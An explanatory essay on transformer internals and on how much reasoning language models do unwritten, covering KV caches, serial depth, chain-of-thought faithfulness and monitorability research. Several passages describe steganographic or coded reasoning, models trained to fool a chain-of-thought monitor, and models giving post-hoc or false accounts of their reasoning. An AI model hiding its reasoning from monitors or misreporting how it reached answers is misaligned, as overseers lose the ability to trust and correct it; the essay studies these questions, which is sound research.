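# Latent and verbalised reasoning in language models, and whether changing the context disrupts the unwritten part

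## How a transformer carries information from one token to the next

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. Verbalised reasoning is the part of a model's reasoning that appears there as steps a reader can follow, while latent reasoning happens only in the numbers inside the model. The two are hard to separate because the numbers a model computes while processing one word stay available while it processes later words. This has led to the worry that rewording, shortening or deleting earlier text might make later output worse by disturbing unwritten intermediate results, even where a reader would say that nothing important was missing.

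How plausible that is depends on which internal results a model can pass from one word to a later one, and on what happens to those results when the text changes. Nearly all leading models are built on the transformer, a neural network design from 2017.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich et al., 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. One run of this function is called a forward pass. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred forward passes.

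In a forward pass, each token starts as an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned for that token during training. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the vector has 2,560 entries. It then goes up through a stack of layers; GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each position in the text as having one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back. Because layers only add, the vector at any point in the stack is the original embedding plus everything the layers below have contributed, and information persists until a higher layer cancels it.

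Each layer has two parts: attention, which is the only part that moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. After the top layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The logits determine each token's probability.

### Attention and the cached states

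Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, so that $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding. Attention in layer $\ell$ begins by computing three shorter vectors at each position, a query, a key and a value. Leaving out a normalising step, they are

$$q_i = R_i W_Q h_i^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad k_i = R_i W_K h_i^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i^{(\ell-1)}.$$

The weights in the matrices $W$ are fixed after training. $R_i$ is a rotation whose angle depends only on the position $i$. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) explains that without the rotation or something similar, a key would get the same score wherever it stood in the sequence, and word order would make no difference. Values are not rotated.

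The query at position $i$ then meets the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The weight $a_{ij}$ measures how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$ compared with the other keys, and $r_i$ is the weighted sum of the values. The layer multiplies $r_i$ by one more matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at $i$. An attention head is a unit that performs all these steps. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so different heads can retrieve different information.

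The sum stops at $i$, so later text cannot affect an earlier position. A token's keys and values therefore stay the same as the text grows, and software can store them in a KV cache, whose contents are the cached states. The cache does not hold a token's query because no other position uses it. Eyuboglu and colleagues distinguish two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. During decoding, it generates one token at a time, and each new token attends to the stored keys and values and adds its own.

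*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache for Gemma 3 4B at 136 KB per token, or nearly 70,000 numbers. Above the first layer, those numbers reflect the preceding text as well as the token itself. If a model keeps an unwritten intermediate result for later use, the result has to be in the cache.

### What a later token can read

When a three-layer model processes a text of three tokens, A, B and C, each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below. At each layer, C can therefore get from B only what the layers below computed at B's position.

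| State at position B | What it can depend on | Lowest layer at which C can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | B alone | Layer 1 |
| Output of layer 1 | A and B, after one round of mixing | Layer 2 |
| Output of layer 2 | A and B, after two rounds | Layer 3 |
| Output of layer 3 | A and B, after three rounds | None |

Suppose the model has computed an intermediate result at B by the end of layer 2. Layer 3 at C can use it, but layers 1 and 2 at C cannot, because their inputs come from below layer 2's output. If the result needed all three layers at B, no later token can access it through attention, because there is no layer 4 to compute a key or a value from it. Adding a fourth token D does not help, because D can also use the layer-2 result only at layer 3, its last layer. In general, a state formed at one layer can feed only higher layers, at its own position or at later ones.

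Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, found what looks like a practical problem caused by this rule. If a model is told that a man is going fishing and walks over to the bank, and is then asked whether he can make an ATM transaction, it may answer yes. They attribute this to the question's tokens attending to "bank" at a low layer, before the layers at "bank" have used the fishing clue to determine which kind of bank it is. They tested this on Gemma 2 9B by blocking attention to the clue. Accuracy fell when they blocked it in the first half of the layers and hardly changed when they blocked it in later layers. This is what one would expect if anything the upper layers compute about "bank" comes too late to affect the answer.

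### Serial depth, and the way back down

Information in a transformer's hidden activations can move only up to the next layer or right to a later token. A path can move right any number of times, but it can move up only as many times as there are layers. A longer text therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it adds hardly any serial depth, which is the number of steps that can happen one after another.

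The essay *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* argues that filler tokens, such as dots that carry no information about the problem, make each layer wider, whereas a chain of thought adds layers. A commenter correctly noted that with more room for parallel work, a step that would otherwise take several layers may fit into fewer, so the model may be able to solve a problem that looks serial to a human. The limit is strict only when the computation cannot be done in fewer layers.

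Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify the argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the longest computation a model can do without passing through something interpretable, such as a token. They measure it in elementary operations because what counts as one layer is partly a matter of convention. For a transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of width $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, this depth grows at most in proportion to $L(\log T + \log D)$. The $\log T$ term arises because attention adds up $T$ terms, and adding them in pairs takes $\log_2 T$ rounds. For Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$. At the model's full context length of some 131,000 tokens, the bound is 11,662, only 3% more than for a single token. In a recurrent network, where a hidden state passes directly from each token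 to the next, the bound grows with $T$ rather than $\log T$.

These figures are upper limits and don't measure how much of the available depth a trained model uses. Eleven thousand operations in a row leave room for a good deal of unwritten work. The theory is even less useful for predicting failure. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) starts from a theorem that a single forward pass must fail at a task of depth $L$ if $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ their dimension, $p$ the bits of precision and $n$ the length of the input. With 32 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits, the theorem applies only to inputs of at least $2^{256}$ tokens, even for $L = 1$. The paper treats the bound as a conceptual motivation, which seems the right use for it, and the limit in practice has to be measured.

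There is one way back down. When the model emits a token, the output of the top layer has selected that token, and on the next forward pass its embedding enters at the bottom with the whole stack of layers ahead of it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, observe that in a standard transformer the chain of thought is the only path by which information can flow from later layers to earlier ones. In the example above, a result that took all three layers at B was out of reach for every later token. Once the model writes it down, every layer of every later token can use it. Some experimental designs feed the top vector straight back in instead of a token, and then the bottleneck is gone. (Korbak and colleagues add that a result's passing through the text does not guarantee that people can understand it there.)

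However, one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can convey at most about 17 bits, while a single residual vector in Gemma 3 4B takes up about 41,000 bits. Most of what the model computed while choosing a word therefore stays in the cached states. A result formed at layer 10 of the fifth token is still available to layer 11 of the five-hundredth token, which can combine it with whatever the model has written in between. The result can reach layers below 11 only through the text.

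### The same text gives the same states

All of these operations are fixed functions of the tokens, so the text and the model's weights together determine every cached state. Randomness enters when the software samples a token, and it affects later cached states only through which token was chosen. The cache therefore holds nothing that the model can't recompute from the text. A provider can delete the cache between two messages and rebuild the same states from the transcript.

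Qasim and colleagues checked this on six small models, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always choosing the most probable token. Without the cache, the model reprocessed the entire sequence for every token. All six models produced the same 30 tokens both ways, and the cached runs were 1.7 to 3.8 times faster.

The equality holds up to numerical error, which is not always negligible. Computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from an AI company, gives an extreme case: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, and $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. The essay also explains why commercial models give varying answers even on settings that should eliminate randomness. The load on the server determines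 how many requests it processes together, which affects the order of the additions.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared cached and uncached runs of three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems. At 16-bit precision, every pair of runs diverged within 128 tokens. At 32-bit precision, the differences in wording vanished, which suggests that rounding caused them. Qasim and colleagues, however, report a perfect match. Their outputs were much shorter, and they used other models and software, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains the conflicting results. Chodavarapu and Xu also found higher accuracy with the cache in eight of nine conditions and infer that the rounding errors have a consistent direction. They may be right, but the scores are weak evidence about reasoning because answers were cut off at 128 tokens.

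Recomputing unchanged text restores the same states, apart from small rounding differences. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, these differences can change which one is chosen, and the wording then increasingly differs from what the original states would have produced.

### What an edit changes

When someone alters a passage in the middle of a text, *PatchKV* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into a prefix before the edit, the altered span, and a suffix whose words are unchanged.

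The states in the prefix, the text before a change, stay the same because no position depends on later text. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, measured a deviation of exactly 0.0 in the prefix after changing a later value. The altered span has new tokens and therefore needs new states. The suffix has the same tokens but a different history, so the effect on its states has to be considered one layer at a time.

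If we replace B in the sequence A, B, C with another token, B′, the first-layer key and value at C do not change, because they depend only on C's embedding and position. (*LaCache* (2026) uses the same fact to save computation in a different family of language models.) But attention in layer 1 now mixes the value of B′, instead of the value of B, into the residual stream at C. This changes the output of layer 1 at C, and therefore C's keys and values in layer 2 and every layer above.

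If the edit also changes the length of the passage, the suffix shifts to new positions, so its keys need a different rotation at every layer, including the first. Software can make this correction with arithmetic, without running the model. Values aren't rotated, so they don't need this correction.

Yang and colleagues measured the size of the disturbance in three models of 9 to 70 billion parameters. They compared each suffix token's values before and after the edit by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The similarity was 0.68 to 0.75 for tokens just after the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the suffix. Most of the change is local, but a small change in a distant state can still affect the output. When the researchers recomputed only the states near the edit, the model continued the text exactly as it should in 81 to 87% of cases. Also recomputing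 a few distant blocks that received a lot of attention raised this to 95–97%, while recomputing the same number of randomly chosen blocks gave no consistent gain.

After an edit to the context, the states the model works from depend on the software. Ordinary prefix caching keeps the states up to the first altered token and recomputes the rest, so the new states are exactly what they would be if the edited text had been there from the start. Other systems save time by deleting the removed passage's cache entries and keeping the old states for the text after it. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, point out that those states remain conditioned on the deleted passage. "Deleting earlier context" can therefore mean removing a passage along with its influence on everything after it, or removing the passage but leaving much of that influence in place.

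### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

Researchers who want to know what the internal states contain rely mostly on a few methods.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property, such as whether a model will refuse a request, from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it. Li makes this point about a probe that recovers a model's conclusion from its cached states. Those states also encode the raw facts behind the conclusion, and a probe will detect both.

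The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and needs no training. To follow a yes-or-no answer, Lepori and colleagues computed the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" at each layer, using the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ at the final token. They found that in Gemma 2 9B the eventual answer became visible at about layer 20, roughly halfway up. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the unembedding mostly interacts with a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, so a result held in the others may not show up in the lens as any word.

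Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on a particular internal state. The experimenter runs the model on a donor text and a recipient text, copies internal states from the donor run into the recipient run, and checks whether the answer changes to match the donor's. Qasim and colleagues used a question about the capital of Australia as the donor and one about the language of France as the recipient. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they patched, but the architecture guarantees that result because they had replaced the recipient's residual stream with the donor's. Patching is more informative when the experimenter copies only a few states, because a changed answer then shows where the model held the information that the answer depended on. However, the model is then running on a mixture of states that no actual text would have produced.

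## What counts as latent reasoning and what counts as verbalised reasoning

Both terms apply to individual steps. A step is an intermediate result that a model computes and that its answer depends on. It is verbalised if a reader can recover it from the ordinary meaning of the text, and latent if the model computes it in its activations and the text does not state it. Most answers involve both. When a model writes that the square root of 169 is 13, it has verbalised the 13, but whatever it computed to find the root is latent. A result can be latent when the model first computes it and verbalised later. A chain of thought that a company hides from its users is still verbalised reasoning, because the distinction does not depend on who sees the text.

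A step, latent or written, counts as reasoning only if the answer depends on it. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes implicit reasoning as reasoning that happens without intermediate text, which leaves open what in the activations counts as a step. Wang's *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) is stricter and counts only hidden states that carry intermediate commitments relevant to the task. Some written steps seem to fail the condition too. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on a study of open models in which 30 to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

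### What the text can leave out or get wrong

People use "hidden reasoning" to mean several things. In the simplest case, the model computes a step without writing it down. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy posted on the forum LessWrong, calls this hidden parallelized reasoning. It uses "neuralese" only for reasoning of unlimited depth in activations, which an ordinary transformer can't do because it requires recurrence.

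A model might also write its steps in a code. The text may look normal but hide a message, which is called steganography, or it may drift into a private shorthand. Encoded steps are neither latent nor verbalised, because they are in the text but not in its ordinary meaning. They pass through tokens, so the model can chain any number of them. A paraphrase that keeps the ordinary meaning can erase the code, whereas the model may well compute the same latent result again from the new wording.

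Sometimes the written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer, such as a suggested answer in the prompt. Such an influence need not be a step towards the answer. It can affect which considerations the model writes down, in which case the text may include every step but omit the reason the model chose those steps.

Finally, the model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a linear probe could predict the eventual answer from the residual stream before the model wrote any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer. The model then sometimes invented premises to support the new, wrong answer, and sometimes reached a conclusion that did not follow from its written reasoning.

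How badly each of these damages the text as a record depends on what one expects a record to do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: altering a step should affect the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion should come from the stated reasoning and not from some other source.
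- Completeness: the text should disclose every critical cause.
- Soundness: the steps should meet normal standards of correct reasoning. This one is looser, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

Verbalised reasoning does not have to include every internal computation. The text can be a partial record, which includes some steps that contributed to the answer and omits others, or a false one, which describes a process that did not produce the answer.

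A text is partial if it leaves out reasoning steps or an influence on the answer. Omitting an influence makes it false only if the text presents something else as the deciding reason. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) defend this distinction in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that a linear account of a computation spread across a whole network has to leave something out. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. This is true for someone auditing a medical system, but it doesn't change whether a text is partial or false. A coded text is partial if it is merely unreadable, and false if its plain reading gives a different account of the reasoning. A justification composed afterwards is false as an account of how the model reached its answer, even if every sentence in it is true and it works as a proof.

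### Three readings of why writing helps

Models often solve more problems when they write out their working. Wang distinguishes three explanations. The first is that the text is the reasoning, and the hidden states matter because they produce it. The second is that writing the text gives the model more serial compute, meaning extra rounds of calculation, and the content of the text is secondary. The third is that the reasoning is a latent process that the text partly expresses. These explanations lead to different predictions about the effects of interfering with the model.

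| Change | If the text is the reasoning | If the text buys compute | If the text partly voices a latent process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written step gets a different value | The answer follows the new value | The answer stays the same | The answer often stays the same, if the model has also worked out the value internally |
| The wording changes but not the meaning | No effect | No effect at similar length | No effect only if the model computes the same unwritten results from the new wording |
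| Filler of the same length replaces the text | The benefit disappears | Most of the benefit remains | The benefit remains as far as the model can do the steps unwritten |
| The text stays and someone alters the internal states | Little effect unless the later text changes | No effect specific to the states altered | The answer changes |

The disruption hypothesis can be true of a task only if the third reading is, because on the other two readings a faithful paraphrase should do no harm. But the third reading doesn't imply the hypothesis, since a latent process could be robust to rewording.

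Wang argues that most experiments cannot show whether reasoning depends on the text, the model's internal states or the amount of computation, because asking for a chain of thought changes all three at once. Wang proposes comparing six conditions: a baseline, a targeted change to the text, a control text that uses the same amount of computation, a targeted change to the states, a sham change to the states, and extra computation alone. In Wang's own tests on three models, the best method varied with the task. Latent methods led by 1.9 percentage points on grade-school mathematics when computation was equal. Text methods led by 2.3 points on questions that require combining several documents, and extra computation led by 3.4 points on harder mathematics. No method clearly led on programming.

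On the grade-school problems, keeping the relevant states while corrupting the text scored 4.9 points higher than keeping the text while disabling the states. On the document questions, it scored 1.9 points lower. This favours the third reading for ordinary problems, but only slightly, because the gaps are small and the text methods did better on a task that Wang had designed to depend on a written plan. The design also has the usual weakness of activation patching, because an experimenter can keep the old states under a corrupted text only by patching them in.

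Wang says that meaningless filler can sometimes preserve much of the benefit of a chain of thought, and counts this as support for the compute reading. But filler adds hardly any serial depth, so such a result would show that the model benefits from more parallel work. Schulz (2025) makes the distinction more carefully in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, saying that token content can carry steps that build on one another, while token positions by themselves offer room for parallel processing.

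### Recall or reasoning

Suppose a model answers "36 + 59 =" with only "95". Barez and colleagues describe an earlier study that traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Some internal features acted like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and others did the calculation. The answer depended on these intermediate results, so the model reasoned latently and verbalised none of that reasoning.

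When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues place this under latent shortcuts, a category they label "lossy, not false". That label seems generous, because the explanation omits the lookup and also falsely presents the schoolbook procedure as the way the model got the answer. Since the model gave this explanation after answering, it is little evidence of whether a chain of thought written before the answer would have been more accurate.

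A two-step factual question is harder to classify. Asked which currency people use in the country where the Taj Mahal is, a model may answer "rupee" at once. It may have identified the country as India and then recalled its currency, or it may have seen "Taj Mahal" and "rupee" together often enough to connect them directly. Only the first route contains a latent step, and the correct answer alone doesn't show which route the model took. Activation patching can in principle distinguish them. If the experimenter replaces the internal representation of India with that of Japan and the answer becomes "yen", the model was using the intermediate country.

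The main argument against calling unwritten computation "reasoning" is that the word could also cover pattern completion. Singh, Le and colleagues, in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, ask which of the two produces correct answers without written steps. Hagendorff (2025) calls the jump from the end of a sum to its result a "reasoning leap", but also grants that predicting any apt token takes a minimal degree of "reasoning". If the word covers even finishing a stock phrase, it isn't much use. A structural objection is that the model cannot take a conclusion back to a lower layer and revise it within a forward pass, and checking one's own conclusions is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

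On the other hand, a model that computes "India" and then uses it performs the same steps in the same order as a written chain would, and changing the intermediate result changes the answer. It would be odd to call the same operation reasoning only when the model prints it. It is sensible to call the process reasoning when there is evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate result, and recall when there isn't. Many cases remain undecided because few studies change the intermediate result to see whether the answer changes.

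### A right answer after a wrong derivation

A model might write that the third side of a triangle is 16, then calculate the perimeter using the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The correct value must have come from somewhere other than the written step. If the model computed or retrieved it internally, that computation was latent, and the text is false at that step, though the rest may be accurate.

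*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) studied how models recover from wrong steps by inserting errors into the working for mathematical word problems. The researchers checked by hand that each error would have led to a wrong answer if the model had carried it forward. They called a recovery faithful when the text identified the error and unfaithful when it did not. A right answer after a wrong step is therefore not enough to show latent reasoning, because the model may have verbalised the correction, for example by writing "wait, that should be 13".

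It is less clear how often silent correction happens when nobody has planted an error. An appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a dedicated search for silent corrections that found none except where the model had probably met the question in training and may have remembered the answer. Barez and colleagues nonetheless cite the paper as having documented silent correction. *GRACE* (2026) reports that 49.5% of the reasoning texts with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer, but there "unfaithful" means unsupported by the documents the model was given. According to the paper, the model gets to the right answer either by using a memorised fact that happens to agree with it or by correcting itself in a later written step. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of the correcting was latent.

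### A number the model has not said

If a user asks a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret, and it replies "done", its cached states can't contain an arbitrarily chosen number. The same text gives the same states, so they can't hold a 3 in one conversation and an 8 in another when the request and reply are identical. They can hold anything the text implies. For example, a model asked for the sum of 36 and 59 can compute 95 and keep it unwritten, because the text fixes the answer, but nothing in the request for a secret number fixes which number it is.

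The states could still lean towards one number, the same in every conversation. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested for a settled number in 17 models. They asked each model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 and then, in separate conversations, whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times each. If the model has a number $x$ before the question $Q_i$ arrives and answers honestly, then

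$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid Q_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x = i) = 1.$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, so they denied nearly every number. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, at 1.085, and most of its yeses were for seven. However, its sum was 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the result near 1 for the range 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence. The test assumes honesty, since a model could in theory have a number and deny it, but a single fixed number would hardly explain a sum above 2.

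In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a game like twenty questions. The model secretly picked one of ten items and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked. The reported item changed at least once in 94 to 100% of the dialogues, and the researchers concluded that the model's internal target drifts.

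Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that there was no target to drift, because each query adds text that produces new states, and the model picks an item when it has to name one. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such a report as evidence of an earlier choice. When two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, had to choose secretly among ten options, their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability and the drift almost disappeared. This is the better explanation of Luo and colleagues' result, because it relies only on the architecture and the control condition confirms that the models can keep to a choice once it is in the text.

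Contradictions during a game are weaker evidence. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others by size, weight and similar properties. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of trials. When the researchers told it the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5%. Many of the contradictions must therefore have been simply mistakes in comparing objects.

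Consistent answers do not prove that a secret exists, either. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, simulated a game in which a player guesses a five-digit number and learns how many digits are right. Games averaged 5.92 guesses both with an honest host and with a host that had no number but always gave an answer that fitted its earlier ones. ChatGPT Voice, however, contradicted itself in all five games they played with it in November 2026. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed it, the assistant said that only two digits were right.

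Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that if two secret words both fit the conversation so far but require different replies to a guess, a model that sees only the conversation cannot be reliably right about both. Its reply has the same probabilities whichever word is the secret. They also tested four open models by splitting games of hangman into copies after four turns. In one copy the model had to reveal its word, and in the others it had to confirm or deny each of five candidates. The models stuck to a single word in 2 to 12% of games.

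When the software kept the models' hidden reasoning text from turn to turn, the figure rose to 82–98%. The player still couldn't see the word, but the model had written it down, so this was verbalised reasoning. The model still has to use what it wrote, though. When the task was to play a patient with a secret illness, keeping the reasoning raised one model's score only from 12% to 16%.

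## How much a model can work out without writing it down

A model can leave out of its text anything the text implies, as long as its layers are deep enough to derive it. Theory sets only a loose limit on how much a model can derive this way, so researchers directly measure what it can do without chain of thought (no-CoT). They turn off the model's reasoning mode, ask for the answer alone, and count a reply only if it goes straight to the answer. The model then has to produce the first token of the answer in a single forward pass over the question.

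### Chains of two and three facts

The simplest test is the two-hop question, in which the model must find one fact and use it to look up another. The Taj Mahal question is an example, but a model might answer it from a memorised association. In 2024, researchers ruled that out by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. One training document might state whom an invented person married, and another where that spouse was born, but no text connected the person to the birthplace.

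Without a chain of thought, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew from pretraining. The success is more informative, because a model can't have memorised a connection between the final answer and a person who does not exist, so it must have worked out the middle item and used it. The failure may reflect how fine-tuning stores facts more than how well the models reason. The second lookup has to happen in a higher layer than the first, and if fine-tuning stores a new fact only in the lower layers, the model has already passed the layers holding the second fact by the time it has worked out the middle item.

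In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well models could combine facts they already know without writing out their reasoning. The questions combined facts in ways that nobody is likely to have written down. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

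Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy drops more steeply between three and four hops than accumulating errors would produce. If the model joined each pair of facts correctly 60% of the time, it would answer $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of three-hop questions correctly, close to what Greenblatt found, and 22% of four-hop questions, well above chance. The steeper drop looks more like the model running out of layers, although the longer questions may also have been harder in other ways. Gemini 3 Pro is a year old, and current models probably drop off at a different point.

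Accuracy depends on how hard the questions are, so some researchers convert it into a time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In December 2025 Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems without chain of thought, with a doubling time of nine months. Another weakness of his method is that a model estimated the human times.

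OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it before release and measured a no-CoT mathematics horizon of about 30 minutes, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong that quotes the model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model). The commentary's author had expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability, and Greenblatt's trend gives 7 to 8 minutes for that date. Astra's result and Greenblatt's trend come from different sets of problems, and the institute warned that Astra might have met some of the test problems in training, which would inflate its result. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because OpenAI does not give the public a way to turn off Astra's reasoning.

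If models become able to do longer tasks without writing out their reasoning, changing the context could become either more or less disruptive. A model that does work in its activations that would take a person half an hour has more unwritten results that a change of context could disturb, but it is also better able to derive them again from the remaining text.

### Perplexity and unwritten ability

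Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes of such increases at OpenAI. They studied pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated text. They used two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. Lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) was associated with better no-CoT reasoning, as were some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

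Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ to the token that actually comes next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*) proposed perplexity as a measure that AI companies could share when setting safety standards, and published OpenAI's figures.

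Perplexity and no-CoT capability are likely to improve together, because pretraining requires the model to predict each token in one forward pass, without writing any reasoning first. When a textbook states a problem and then gives the answer without the working, a model that can solve the problem in its activations assigns the answer a higher probability and so has a lower loss. Most tokens don't require this kind of problem-solving, but as a model learns the easy regularities, more of the remaining improvement may have to come from tokens that do.

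*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of the finished models, and argues that lowering perplexity therefore makes models harder to monitor. The two parts of this argument aren't equally secure.

The claim about capability rests on a correlation and a plausible mechanism, but models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and to differ in many other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. If perplexity is what matters, no-CoT capability should hardly have risen between these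 two models, and if it did rise, later training or the choice of data must have contributed.

Even the flat stretch may be partly an artefact of a change in tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for the new tokeniser OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a passage with a total loss of 50 is cut into 25 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the same passage is cut into 20 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, its perplexity is 12.2. A better model with longer tokens can therefore show no improvement in perplexity.

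The step from capability to monitorability is weaker, because a model that can do without writing may still write. There is some evidence that length matters: OpenAI found in earlier work, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, so a model that needs fewer words gives its monitor less to go on. But developers can also train for informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for chains of thought that carry information about their own output. In symbols, with $C$ the chain of thought and $Y$ the output, the quantity is the mutual information

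$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

the amount by which reading $C$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Y$. The training needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to please one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less monitorable, by compressing it, by teaching the model to fool a monitor, or by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three.

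Such training doesn't remove a model's ability to reason without writing, and a model with a reason to hide something could still use it. Draganover's inference therefore holds best for a model that is trying not to reveal its reasoning, on tasks short enough to do without writing any reasoning down. In ordinary use, lower perplexity lets a model write less, but what it actually writes depends on later training.

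### Looped transformers

Architecture was the other influence on no-CoT capability in the OpenAI study. The design that has attracted the most attention is the looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer. It runs a block of layers, then feeds the output back through the same layers before choosing a token.

In the earlier three-layer example, token C could not read a result that took all three layers to compute at token B. If the model runs its three layers twice, the second run serves as layers 4 to 6. The result at B is ready at the end of the first run, so C can read it at the start of the second without the model having to write it out as a token first. Both runs use the same weights, so the extra depth adds no parameters.

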